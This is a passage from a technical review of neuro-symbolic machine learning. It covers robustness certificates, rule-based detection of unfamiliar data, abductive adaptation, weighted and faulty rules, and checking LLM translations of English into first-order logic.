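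The method's bounds are loose. The probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to 1, so they cannot both be at their lower limits, and the true minimum is 0.792. Loose bounds never lead the method to certify an unsafe case, but they can prevent it from certifying a safe one. Computing exact bounds on the rule's output would require checking the 2^n combinations of upper and lower limits for n probabilities. Manginas and colleagues prove that computing exact bounds from the uncompiled rules is NP^#P-hard, so in practice it becomes unmanageable as the rules grow.

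On digit addition with ε = 0.001, the fast method certified 90.6% of two-digit sums and 76.7% of five-digit sums. A hybrid that computed exact bounds for the rule certified 90.6% and 78.3%, so the fast method's conservative bounds reduced the certified share only slightly. With ε = 0.01 and five digits, the hybrid did not finish any case in 72 hours.

But the budgets are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, and a thirtieth of the budget that Richards and colleagues used for digits. On real dashcam images, the method took only 0.09 seconds per image. It certified 82.6% of the images at ε = 0.0001, 6.2% at 0.0005, and none at 0.001. Because the bounds are loose, not certifying an image does not prove that such small changes would cause a failure. Manginas and colleagues expect that tighter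 bounds and training designed for verification will allow larger budgets.

The driving certificate establishes only that the action agrees with the detector's output, which may be wrong. If an attack hides a red light from the detector and also makes the second network output a command to accelerate, the outputs satisfy both rules even though the car drives through the light.

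## Using rule violations to detect and adapt to new data

If a system's readings break a rule that holds in the world, at least one reading is wrong. Detecting this requires no labels, so a system can treat violations on new data as a warning. It can also try to correct itself by adjusting the network until the violations stop.

### The probability of consistency as an alarm

A graded version of the alarm is the probability that the readings satisfy K. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this number. Take a traffic light again, where exactly one of three colours must be on. If the network gives 0.98 to red, 0.02 to amber and 0.01 to green, the probability is

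$$0.98 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 0.951$$

The confused readings from the earlier example (0.6, 0.55 and 0.1) give 0.459. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would accept the first image and flag the second.

If the first image really shows an amber light but a new camera's colour balance makes it look red, the probability is still 0.951 and there is no alarm, because the probability depends only on whether the readings are consistent with each other. In digit addition, where K excludes no pair, the probability is always 1. A rule about single inputs also misses a change in how often each class occurs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives medical screening and fraud detection as applications where such changes arise naturally.

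False alarms can also occur because the probability that the rule holds falls when the network's confidence is low. Readings of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 give only 0.536, although red is the only colour above 0.5. The probability also falls as labels are added. If exactly one of 41 labels must be on and the network reads each with 98% confidence, the probability is 0.44, lower than for the confused traffic light readings. A designer therefore has to set the threshold separately for each rule, using familiar data.

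### Detectors built from rules

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) presents a detector that uses a yes-or-no version of this check. For German traffic signs, three separate networks predict the sign's class, colour and shape, and the rules state which colour and shape each class must have. Of the 1,720 possible combinations, 43 are valid. The system flags any image with an invalid combination and scores the others by the networks' uncertainty.

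The table compares this detector, LogicOOD, with alternatives on images of signs, primates and fruit. The "Same networks, no rules" method averages the networks' uncertainty. Mahalanobis and ViM detect unusual patterns in a network's internal activity. The table reports AUROC, the percentage chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher outlier score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50.

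| Detector | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules alone | 86.1 | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| Same networks, no rules | 99.8 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| LogicOOD | 99.9 | 92.2 | 98.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.7 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| ViM | 97.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |

On signs, the rules improve a detector that is already very accurate. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, LogicOOD wrongly rejects 0.60% of the signs, compared with 0.99% without the rules. The unfamiliar images were unrelated pictures, such as textures, so the test doesn't show whether the rules would help flag a sign in fog or from another country as unfamiliar.

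The score for the rules alone indicates how many unfamiliar images they miss. For a yes-or-no detector, an AUROC of 86.1% means that it rejects about 72 percentage points more of the unfamiliar images than of the signs, so up to 28% of the unfamiliar images passed. Only one combination in 40 is valid, but the readings are not random, so their errors can form a valid combination. One unfamiliar image looked like a blue disc, and the network classified it as a "keep left" sign with 96% confidence. The colour and shape networks reported a blue circle, which is what the rules require for that sign. An extra network trained to recognise whether an image shows a traffic sign also accepted it.

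On primates, the rules made results worse. They came from an existing hierarchy of concepts, with statements such as "every gibbon is a lesser ape", and the system needed eight readings per image. Each additional reading adds a chance of a mistake, and one mistake can make a familiar image look inconsistent. Kirchheim and colleagues point out that adding rules can only make the rule check reject more images, so a system with too many rules will reject too many images to be usable before it becomes unsafe.

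### Rules with weights

Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, replaced the strict check with weighted rules, as CARE did for adversarial inputs. The outlier score is

$$D(x) = -\sum_i w_i\, \varphi_i(x)$$

where φ is 1 if the readings satisfy rule i and 0 if they do not. The system learns the weights from familiar data. The rule that a stop sign must be a red octagon has a weight of about 4.89, so breaking it raises the score by that amount, and a user can see which rule caused the increase. The full detector multiplies D by a measure of how unusual an ordinary detector finds the image.

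The next table gives AUROC in percent for signs and for CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs. The "shared" column gives the results when the class, colour and shape readings all came from one network instead of three.

| Detector | Signs, separate networks | Signs, shared network | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networks' uncertainty | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.4 |
| Strict rules alone | 86.2 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
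| Weighted rules alone | 86.2 | 53.6 | 84.1 |
| Uncertainty and strict rules | 99.9 | 57.0 | 54.5 |
| Uncertainty and weighted rules | 99.9 | 98.9 | 90.4 |

Weights make no difference on signs with separate networks, where the rules have no exceptions. On faces they appear to make a very large difference, but the face rules include false ones such as "everyone is young" and "anyone wearing heavy makeup has grey hair". A program chose the rules from 702 candidates by how well they separated faces from pictures of textures. Applied strictly, the false rules reject many ordinary faces, so they explain the drop to 51% more than strict logic does. The gain from weights also depends on the baseline. Adding the weighted rules to the Mahalanobis detector raised its score on faces only from 95.1% to 96.0%, which is within the variation between runs.

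Kirchheim and Ortmeier expected the shared network to do worse because its errors would coincide, and they took the drop as confirmation. Coinciding errors are still a reasonable worry, but the false-alarm rates suggest that the drop came mostly from the network recognising colour or shape badly. With 95% of unfamiliar images caught, adding the strict rules raised the share of ordinary signs rejected from 3.3% to 60.0%. That can happen only if the shared network's outputs contradict each other on more than half of the signs it was trained to recognise.

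### One update without labels

After detecting a shift, a system could also adapt to it. Semantic loss needs no labels, so the system can keep minimising it on the new images. Abductive learning instead uses abduction, which means inferring the facts that would best explain what one knows. The network predicts the concepts, a reasoner revises them to the nearest combination that satisfies K, and the network then trains on the revised concepts as if they were labels.

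In abductive learning, a reasoner that breaks ties by confidence revises the readings 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1 to "red only", and the network trains on red = 1, amber = 0 and green = 0. The table shows one gradient step of each method, with a step size of 1 on the raw scores.

| | Red | Amber | Green | Probability that K holds | Probability of red, given K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.100 | 0.459 | 0.53 |
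| After a semantic-loss step | 0.583 | 0.521 | 0.095 | 0.469 | 0.54 |
| After an abductive step | 0.691 | 0.414 | 0.091 | 0.501 | 0.74 |

Both methods move the network towards red, and abductive learning does so much faster. If the light was amber, both have moved it towards the wrong answer, because K gives no reason to prefer one colour over another and the network's initial preference determines the direction. If a camera made every amber light look slightly red, each new image would strengthen the same mistake.

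Adaptation also stops the violation rate from working as an alarm, because both methods raise the probability that K holds whether or not the readings improve. A falling violation rate is therefore no evidence that adaptation succeeded. A designer could keep an unadapted copy of the network as the alarm and check the adapted one on a few labelled images from the new setting.

These methods are more promising when a rule connects a doubtful reading to other evidence, as in Sudoku. In general, they help if the most likely reading consistent with the rules is usually right on the new data. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) addresses the same difficulty in networks that first predict concepts and then use them to predict the answer. It notes that a model's own predictions can be poor labels for adaptation, because the model is often not robust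 to the shift, and it obtains labels from other predictors instead.

*Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints* (2017) most directly tests adaptation through constraints under a real shift. For each input, the method adjusts the network's weights until the output is more likely to obey the constraints. It needs only a function that measures how badly an output breaks them. The method satisfied up to 98% of the constraints, and accuracy improved in almost every case, including on out-of-domain data. Adjusting the weights for each input is safer than continuous retraining if the system restores the original weights afterwards, because a wrong correction then affects only one answer.

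### Finding the readings to revise

An abductive learning system has to choose which readings to change, and the 81 cells of a Sudoku board form 2^81 possible sets. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by adding a "reflection" layer to the network, which marks each cell of the proposed board as trustworthy or suspect. The system erases the suspect cells, and a solver fills them in.

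The rules provide the training signal for this layer. A board scores one point for every row, column and box without a repeated digit, and ten more if the whole board is consistent. The layer's reward is the number of points gained by erasing the suspect cells. An empty board contains no repeats, so the layer could get the full reward by erasing everything. To prevent this, a penalty applies when it keeps less than 80% of the cells.

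Hu and colleagues compared ways to identify suspect cells on boards of handwritten digits. NASR, an earlier system, uses a separate error detector trained on a large artificial dataset.

| How the system chooses suspect cells | Network errors found (%) | Boards solved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 20% with the lowest confidence | 82.6 | 64.3 |
| NASR's error detector | 95.9 | 82.7 |
| Reflection layer | 99.0 | 93.5 |

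The original form of abductive learning had not finished after an hour. Low confidence predicted errors poorly, probably because ordinary training does not teach a network which of its readings conflict. Even one undetected wrong digit can make the puzzle unsolvable.

All of these boards came from the same collection as the training boards, so the comparison covers only in-distribution data. The reflection layer is learned and could fail on unfamiliar handwriting. The solver would still detect contradictions among the remaining digits, but it would miss errors if those digits formed a different valid puzzle.

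Another experiment used puzzles supplied as text and removed the labels from 90% of the 20,000 training boards. Accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 94.7%, which suggests that the rules can partly replace labels. However, the experiment didn't include a system trained on the 2,000 labelled boards alone, so it is unclear how much the unlabelled boards contributed. The labelled and unlabelled boards also came from the same collection, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments with semantic loss, so both results are evidence about scarce labels and not about distribution shift.

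### Training the reasoning part on realistic errors

A learned component that corrects a network has to learn from the kinds of mistakes the network will make in use. This is a problem when people train the two parts one after the other on the same data, because a network is usually much more accurate on its training examples than on new ones.

Suppose a network and a second source of evidence are each used to classify rocks into two types, and their errors are independent. The second source is right 75% of the time on both training data and new data. The network is right 98% of the time on its training data but 70% on new data. When the two disagree on the training data, the network is right in 94% of cases (0.245 out of 0.260), so the reasoning part learns to use the network's answer. On new data, the second source is right in 56% of the disagreements, so still using the network's answer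 makes the system less accurate.

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMind*, describe this problem in a system that identifies rock types from measurements along a borehole. A numerical network, a vote among similar past examples and a language model each predict a rock type. A final language-model step settles disagreements, using a check that flags rock sequences that are rare in the training labels. If this final step is trained only on the network's outputs for wells the network was itself trained on, it encounters few serious conflicts and learns to rely on the network too much.

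The remedy is to train the final reasoning step on held-out predictions. GeoMind divides the training wells into groups, for example five. For each group, it trains a temporary network on the other groups and records that network's predictions for the wells left out. It trains the reasoning step on these predictions, then trains the final network on all the wells. GeoMind keeps each well within one group because neighbouring stretches of a borehole overlap, so splitting a well would put some of the held-out data into training. It also rebuilds the collection of past examples and the counts of rock sequences without the held-out wells.

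Cheng and colleagues tested GeoMind on wells not used in training. It had a higher F1 score than its numerical network alone on all four datasets, for example 0.882 compared with 0.843 on SEAM and 0.374 compared with 0.345 on FORCE. But their tests of individual components do not isolate the effect of the held-out predictions, so the size of that benefit is unknown. Three of the datasets have only three or four training wells, which allows few groups and leaves each temporary network with little data. Held-out wells also reproduce only the differences among the training wells, so a new region with different rocks or instruments could cause worse errors than any the reasoning part encountered in training.

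### Abstaining and asking a person

When the readings break a rule, a system can decline to answer instead of guessing at a correction. The best evidence for this comes from the primate test, even though the rules made LogicOOD worse at detecting unfamiliar images there. Rejections of familiar images counted as false alarms in that test, but they often flagged real mistakes. The network had misclassified 46.8% of the familiar images that LogicOOD rejected, compared with 18.6% of all familiar images.

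If the rules rejected a fifth of the familiar images, for instance, the error rate on the rest would fall from 18.6% to about 11.5%, but more than half of the rejected images would have been classified correctly. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be and what happens to the rejected images. A car in traffic still has to act when its system rejects an image, so it needs a safe fallback such as slowing down.

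A person can often settle a rejected case quickly because the broken rule shows what to check. In one of Kirchheim and colleagues' examples, the network classified a partly hidden sign as "keep right" with 96% confidence, but the other two networks correctly identified a yellow square. A reviewer would need to check only the class. When every reading is consistent with the rules, the rules can't show what to check, and disagreement within an ensemble such as BEARS is a better guide.

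Labels from people can also keep adaptation from reinforcing a mistake. If someone labels the confusing traffic light as amber, one training step of the same size changes the readings from 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1 to 0.45, 0.66 and 0.09, and amber becomes the only colour above 0.5. People cannot label everything, and *WISE-ATTA* (2026) addresses when to ask for labels during adaptation on a limited budget. Asking only about violations would miss misreadings that are confident and consistent with the rules, so some of that budget should go to randomly chosen images that broke no rule.

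## Rules that are wrong, incomplete or mistranslated

A broken rule reveals a misreading only if the rule is true. Similarly, the correct output must satisfy K for the enforcement guarantee to hold. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints may worsen a system's performance or push its answers away from the data.

### Exceptions and rule weights

The CIFAR-10 rule that aeroplanes have wheels fails for photographs of aeroplanes that have retracted them in flight. Suppose a classifier gives "aeroplane" a probability of p, and a separate detector gives a probability of v that wheels are visible. A hard rule excludes every aeroplane without visible wheels. A weighted rule instead multiplies the probability of that combination by e^(−w), where w is the weight, and then rescales. If the two readings are independent, the odds of an aeroplane become

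$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \big[\,v + (1-v)\,e^{-w}\,\big]$$

A weight of 0 switches the rule off, and an infinite weight makes it a hard constraint. The table shows the result for an aeroplane in flight with p = 0.95 and v = 0.03. The last column gives the confidence the classifier needs for "aeroplane" to remain the more probable answer.

| Weight | Factor applied to the odds | Probability of an aeroplane | Confidence needed (%) |
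| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.88 | 72.1 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.75 | 86.1 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.48 | 95.4 |
| Hard rule | 0.030 | 0.36 | 97.1 |

The hard rule overturns a correct classification, but if the rule has a weight of 2, the classifier's strong evidence can outweigh it. If the detector were certain that no wheels were visible, the hard rule would reduce the probability of an aeroplane to zero, however confident the classifier was, while the weighted rule would leave it at 0.72.

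The weighted rule protects less against mistakes than the hard rule. If the image shows a gull, the hard rule corrects the classifier when the classifier's confidence in "aeroplane" is below 97.1%, but the weighted rule does so only below 86.1%. A gull that produces the same two readings as the aeroplane gets the same probability of 0.75. Such confident mistakes can be common after a shift. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) trained a network on standard playing cards and tested it on a Captain America deck. The network read only 7% of the cards correctly, but its confidence was at least 95% in 96% of its readings.

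A weight learned from data can also become outdated. When neither the classifier nor the detector favours an answer, a weight of w implies that a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−w)) of aeroplanes have visible wheels. If 98% of the aeroplanes in the training photographs show their wheels, the matching weight is ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. In a new collection where only half do, the matching weight is 0, but the old weight would still reduce the probability in the example to 0.49. *Π-NeSy* (2025) describes rules with uncertainty parameters that a designer can set in advance and compare with values learned from data. Repeating this comparison on labelled images from the new setting could reveal that exceptions have become common.

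A designer who knows the exception can write it into the rule, for example by requiring visible wheels only on aeroplanes that are on the ground. This keeps the full protection for parked aircraft, but the extractor must also recognise whether an aeroplane is on the ground. If it gets this wrong, the system will either apply the rule to an aeroplane in flight or fail to apply it to one on the ground.

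### Rules that leave something out

If a program lacks a rule, a system can read its input correctly and still give a wrong answer. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from CLUTRR, a collection of short stories with questions about family relationships. A pretrained model identified the relationships correctly, but the answer was wrong because of limitations in the program. A network trained with Scallop produced the right answer from the false fact that Benjamin is the son of Timothy.

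Training with Scallop rewards correct answers, so if the rules have a gap, the neural network can learn to misread inputs in a way that compensates for it. The accuracy score then hides both problems. Completing the rules later may even lower accuracy, because the correct rules are then applied to false facts.

Rules can also be true but too weak. In an example from Marra and colleagues, the system receives three images of digits, and its only rule is that the first two digits add up to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies this rule, since 0 + 0 = 0.

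More rules should help in theory. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) considers the probability that training arrives at the intended model, M, and what happens when someone adds a true rule, L:

$$P_{\text{new}}(M) = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{a model satisfies } L)}$$

Suppose the intended model has a probability of 10% and satisfies a rule L, and the models that satisfy L have a total probability of 50%. Adding L raises the intended model's probability to 20%. A false rule would exclude the intended model and reduce its probability to zero. But this calculation assumes that a new rule only removes models and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The paper points out that extra knowledge can change the shape of the loss function in unpredictable ways, so even a true rule may make the intended model harder to learn.

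### Approximate knowledge

Many physical formulas are only approximately right. A common rule of thumb is that the power a ship needs grows with the cube of its speed. If marine growth on the hull has raised the power needed by 20%, a formula for a clean hull gives a result 17% too low at every speed. A network trained on recent voyages at 10 to 14 knots can be almost exact in that range. But if it continues in a straight line beyond 14 knots, as a ReLU network does, its prediction for 24 knots is 38% too low.

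*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) compared neural and symbolic models on a similar task. The data came from sensors that recorded conditions on a merchant ship every minute for four years. The models predicted engine power from the ship's speed, its draught, the weather and the time since the last hull cleaning. The shifted test data came from different periods and wind speeds than the training data.

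They also made a synthetic version of the task by replacing the measured power with the output of a physics model. This let them create a "generalisation set" of 2.5 million conditions in which every input varied independently. The set includes combinations ships usually avoid, such as high speed in severe weather. The table gives the typical error in kilowatts (the root mean square error). The symbolic model is a proprietary model from DeepSea, a company that optimises shipping routes. The variational network learns a distribution over its weights.

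| Model | Synthetic, familiar | Synthetic, shifted | Generalisation set | Real, familiar | Real, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 1,084 | 1,116 | 1,487 | 1,296 | 1,985 |
| Variational network | 1,072 | 1,109 | 1,458 | 1,255 | 1,916 |
| Symbolic model | 1,120 | 1,137 | 1,213 | 1,403 | 2,366 |

The symbolic model had the lowest error only on the generalisation set, where its error was 8% higher than on familiar synthetic data, compared with 37% higher for the ordinary network. On real data it was the least accurate, and the shift raised its error by 69%, compared with 53% for both networks.

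Malinin and colleagues see this as a trade-off between broad robustness and accuracy on real data. However, the evidence for broad robustness comes entirely from synthetic answers, which a physics formula generated from the same inputs that the models received. This may have favoured a symbolic model with a similar form. The real data also reflect fouling, sensor drift and unmeasured sea conditions. The results therefore support using symbolic knowledge to handle unusual combinations of known factors, but not changes in factors that the formula omits.

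Networks can partly compensate by providing uncertainty estimates. Malinin and colleagues measured how quickly the error falls as correct values replace the most uncertain predictions, with lower scores being better. On the generalisation set, an ensemble of ten ordinary networks scored 4.20 and an ensemble of ten symbolic models scored 4.41.

One can also keep the formula and fit a correction to it. In the example of the fouled hull, a single accurate measurement at 12 knots would reveal the missing 20%, and the corrected formula would be right at every speed because the example assumes that the percentage is constant. A correction that depends on speed or weather in a complicated way would have to be extrapolated to conditions that were not measured.

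### Learning rules from misread examples

When nobody can state the rule, a system can infer it from examples. FFNSL combines a pretrained network with a program that searches for rules. In one of its tasks, four players each play a card, and the label gives the winner. The system has to learn that the highest card in the suit that player 1 led wins.

For each card, the network's most probable reading becomes a fact, such as "player 1 played the 10 of hearts". The lowest of the four confidences determines the weight of the whole trick (one round of four cards). If the confidences are 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94, the weight is 81, which is 100 times the lowest confidence plus 1. The program then looks for the set of rules H with the lowest score:

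$$S(H) = |H| + \sum_{e\ \text{not explained by}\ H} \text{weight}(e)$$

where |H| is the length of the rules.

Suppose the true rule has a length of 6 and contradicts two misread tricks with weights of 31 and 24, so its score is 6 + 31 + 24 = 61. The rule "player 1 always wins" has a length of 1 but contradicts two correctly read tricks with weights of 81 and 93, so its score is 175. The program chooses the true rule because its score is lower. If every trick had a weight of 10, the scores would be 26 and 21, and the program would choose the false rule. The weights help if the network is less confident in its misreadings than in its correct readings.

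Cunnington and colleagues replaced an increasing share of the training cards with cards from other decks. They compared FFNSL with a random forest (a set of decision trees) and a neural network, both trained on the output of the same card reader. FFNSL learned much more accurate rules until about 90% of the data came from unfamiliar decks. The other two methods needed 100 times as many examples to approach its accuracy. This is probably because all the correctly read tricks support the same short rule, while the misread ones seldom support a common alternative. Some misread tricks also still have the right winner.

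Those scores measure the learned rule on correctly labelled cards. When the system also had to read unfamiliar cards at test time, its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their share, even with the right rule. With one deck designed to mislead the network, FFNSL did worse than the alternatives once more than about 80% of the data were unfamiliar. The alternatives mostly predicted that player 1 would win, which happened in 38.6% of the test tricks.

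The confidence weights made less difference than the worked example might suggest. With an ordinary network on the card task, they did no better than constant weights, because the network was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. They helped under the most severe shift with EDL-GEN, a network trained on artificial outliers to make it less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

In another task, the system had to learn the rules for a valid Sudoku grid from handwritten digits, some rotated by 90 degrees, and the weights helped with both networks. They made little difference with EDL-GEN on colour-altered photographs of crops. On photographs of indoor scenes, they helped the program find a better rule within its ten-minute limit, but Cunnington and colleagues ran that test only once.

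FFNSL also received background knowledge about the Sudoku grid. Much of its advantage on 9 × 9 grids probably came from this knowledge, because a random forest did about as well when it was given features showing whether digits were in the same row, column or block. But on 4 × 4 grids with at least 90% of the data shifted, FFNSL learned more accurate rules when it was given less information about the grid. Cunnington and colleagues explain that with the full information, most of the rules it could choose from were either very good or very bad.

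*Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) also finds that rule learning can tolerate a lot of noise and then fail abruptly. Its system has to identify the operation that produced the labels, such as addition. As noise in the observed predicates increased, accuracy stayed level at first, then collapsed between noise levels of 0.5 and 0.7 for addition and XOR, and between 0.7 and 0.8 for multiplication. These thresholds probably do not apply to systems such as FFNSL that construct new rules, which is much harder than selecting one of a few known operations.

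### Formulas written by a network

A network can also write the rule directly. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, for example, the rule is to add 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. In *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022) trained two transformers on millions of artificial sequences. The symbolic model writes a formula, which ordinary software uses to calculate the next terms. The numeric model predicts the next terms itself.

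On sequences of real numbers like those in training, the symbolic model was more precise than the numeric model. With a tolerance of one part in ten billion, it predicted the next ten terms correctly in 43.3% of cases, compared with 29.0% for the numeric model. With a tolerance of 1%, both models were right in just over 60% of cases.

The symbolic model lost this advantage outside the training range. The training sequences began with values between −10 and 10. When d'Ascoli and colleagues tested sequences that began with values between −100 and 100, the symbolic model's accuracy at 1% tolerance fell from 60.7% to 27.9%, while the numeric model still scored 60.2%. When they used constants that the symbolic model could not represent exactly, it scored 42.1%, and the numeric model again scored 60.2%.

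A correct formula works for any starting values, so the loss must come from the formula-writing network, which learned to recognise sequences in one range. FFNSL avoids this weakness because its program searches for a rule on each new dataset. An error in a formula can also do more damage than an error in a predicted number, since one wrong operator can make every predicted term wrong.

Noise had a similar effect. When the terms varied randomly by about 10%, the symbolic model's accuracy at the strict tolerance fell from 43.3% to 0.9%. A version trained with this noise scored 31.9% on noisy sequences and 38.4% on clean ones.

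One practical advantage of formulas is that the system can test them on the terms it already has. d'Ascoli and colleagues used this test to choose among ten candidate formulas for each sequence from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Given 15 terms, the symbolic model predicted the next ten correctly for 19.2% of the sequences, compared with 27.4% for the numeric model. Many of these sequences have no simple formula.

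### From a sentence to a solver

People usually state rules in ordinary language. A language model can translate them into logic for a solver, much as one writes programs in ViperGPT. Take the sentence "Every student read a book". The model first chooses predicates, such as Student(x), Book(y) and Read(x, y). It then combines them into a formula, and two formulas fit the sentence:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Student}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{Book}(y) \wedge \text{Read}(x,y))\big)$$

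$$\exists y\,\big(\text{Book}(y) \wedge \forall x\,(\text{Student}(x) \rightarrow \text{Read}(x,y))\big)$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The first formula allows each student to have read a different book, whereas the second requires one book that they have all read.

Suppose a user asks whether there is a book that every student read. The solver assumes that no such book exists and looks for a contradiction. The second formula, which says that all the students read the same book, contradicts this assumption, so the solver answers yes. The first formula allows each student to have read a different book. It is consistent with the assumption if, for example, Ann read only *Emma* and Ben read only *Dune*, so the solver answers that the conclusion does not follow. Each answer follows logically from its formula, but only one fits what the writer meant. Marra and colleagues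 point out that a formal guarantee covers the user's requirement only if the formal specification captures it.

This kind of ambiguity is common. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) cite audits in which up to 48% of the sentences in translation datasets had more than one legitimate reading. Ambiguity can also matter for safety. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) discusses the requirement "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". The requirement could mean that every rover can avoid all such areas, or only that there is one particular area that every rover can avoid.

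*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) lists unclear references, negation, words such as "must" and "may", and unstated background knowledge among the main difficulties of translation. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) notes that even an unambiguous sentence does not determine which predicates to use. If a model translates one sentence with Read(x, y) and the next with HasRead(x, y), the solver treats the two as unrelated and may miss a valid conclusion.

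Some methods keep the model from producing formulas that the solver cannot process. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) has the model build a syntax tree that enforces the grammar of logic, so the formula is always well formed. This does not help choose between the two formulas about students and books, because both are well formed.

### Rewording, noise and changed facts

Studies disagree about how well language models translate natural language into first-order logic. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) reports strong results on single sentences for four models, including o3-mini and Qwen3-8B. Clark and Katz tested three older models with 7 billion parameters or fewer on a new set of long sentences, and only 23.1% of the translations matched the reference. On three established collections with simpler sentences, between 66% and 74% matched. A model that translates single sentences well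 can still do poorly on whole problems, because errors accumulate over many sentences.

Rewording a sentence can change its translation even when its meaning stays the same. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found this for two models that translated mathematical statements for the proof systems Lean and Isabelle. Paraphrasing affected both whether the output compiled and how closely it matched the reference. The compilation results are easier to interpret, because the study measured the match with BLEU, which compares wording, and Clark and Katz point out that renaming or reordering parts of a formula can change such scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses a stricter test for proofs, checking whether a translation remains fully correct after the proof is reworded in four styles.

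Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, added irrelevant sentences to logic problems and compared seven models that either answered in ordinary language or translated the problem for a solver. The two approaches were about equally accurate without the added sentences. With them, accuracy stayed at 73% to 74% on average when models answered in ordinary language, but fell by 4 to 11 points when they translated the problem.

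Irrelevant encyclopaedic facts did little harm, probably because the models left them out of the translation into logic. Statements that looked like logic, such as "All dresses are clothes" or "True is not false", did more harm because the models tried to translate them and often produced invalid formulas. When the solver could not read a formula, Hoppe and colleagues substituted a random guess, so part of the loss in accuracy comes from failed translations rather than wrong conclusions. For most kinds of irrelevant sentence, the translations that ran gave more accurate answers than reasoning in ordinary language. This suggests using ordinary-language reasoning when translation fails, although the problems that translate successfully may be easier.

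A different change made the premises contradict common knowledge, for example by stating that men are not mortal. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points for both approaches. A solver uses only the formulas it is given, and the share of invalid formulas did not rise, so the extra mistakes must come from formulas with the wrong meaning. The same could happen when an organisation changes a rule but the model's training data contain mostly the old version. The models in this study, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, are now old, and newer ones may follow such premises more reliably.

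### Checking and repairing translations

The simplest remedy is to send the solver's error message back to the model and ask for a correction. Hoppe and colleagues found that this reduced syntax errors but did not consistently improve accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini, detailed error messages raised accuracy from 73% to 77% on problems with logical distractions, but lowered it from 82% to 78% on those with encyclopaedic ones. The corrected formulas probably ran but still had the wrong meaning.

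Clark and Katz's system, FOL-Proof, checks meaning by listing a sentence's possible readings with a hand-written English grammar instead of a language model. It converts each reading into a formula, and a solver searches for a situation in which that formula and the language model's formula differ in truth value. If no such situation exists, the two are equivalent and FOL-Proof certifies the translation. It rejects a translation only if a complete search finds no match among the readings it can convert. If it can neither certify nor reject a translation, it abstains.

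Clark and Katz used this check to choose among translations from three models on three sets of reasoning problems. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly, then the percentage correct among those the system answered.

| How the system chooses translations | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model, unchecked | 40.7 / 87.2 | 62.7 / 88.9 | 52.7 / 98.8 |
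| First candidate that runs | 76.5 / 85.2 | 85.3 / 88.4 | 51.1 / 98.6 |
| Certified if possible, otherwise unchecked | 79.0 / 88.0 | 92.8 / 96.1 | 87.4 / 100.0 |
| Certified only | 25.5 / 100.0 | 70.2 / 100.0 | 56.7 / 100.0 |

Having several candidate translations lets the system answer many more questions on ProofWriter and RuleTaker, but without a check it does not make the answers more accurate. Accepting only certified translations removes all the errors but leaves many questions unanswered, because the system cannot solve a problem if even one of its sentences lacks a certified translation.

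The perfect accuracy may not hold for ordinary prose. These collections use simple, regular English, and Clark and Katz used a language model to help prepare separate conversion rules for each one. Even so, FOL-Proof abstained on 22% of the correct translations in ProofWriter.

Certification also does not show that a translation has the intended meaning, because FOL-Proof accepts any reading the grammar allows. It would certify either formula about the students. On the long sentences, it accepted ten translations that differed from the reference. Five were genuine ambiguities like the one about books. The other five turned "Some A is not P" into "No A is P", which the grammar permits but people rarely mean. Clark and Katz suggest that accuracy would be 100% if all ten counted as ambiguity, but counting the second five that way is too generous.

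Feedback about meaning can help the model correct itself. Clark and Katz took 500 rejected translations and allowed up to three new attempts at each. Trying again without feedback produced a certified translation in 4.8% of cases, and a short diagnosis of the error raised this to 22.8%. Showing the model the formulas for permitted readings raised it to 62.6%, but the model can then copy a formula without establishing that the writer intended that reading.

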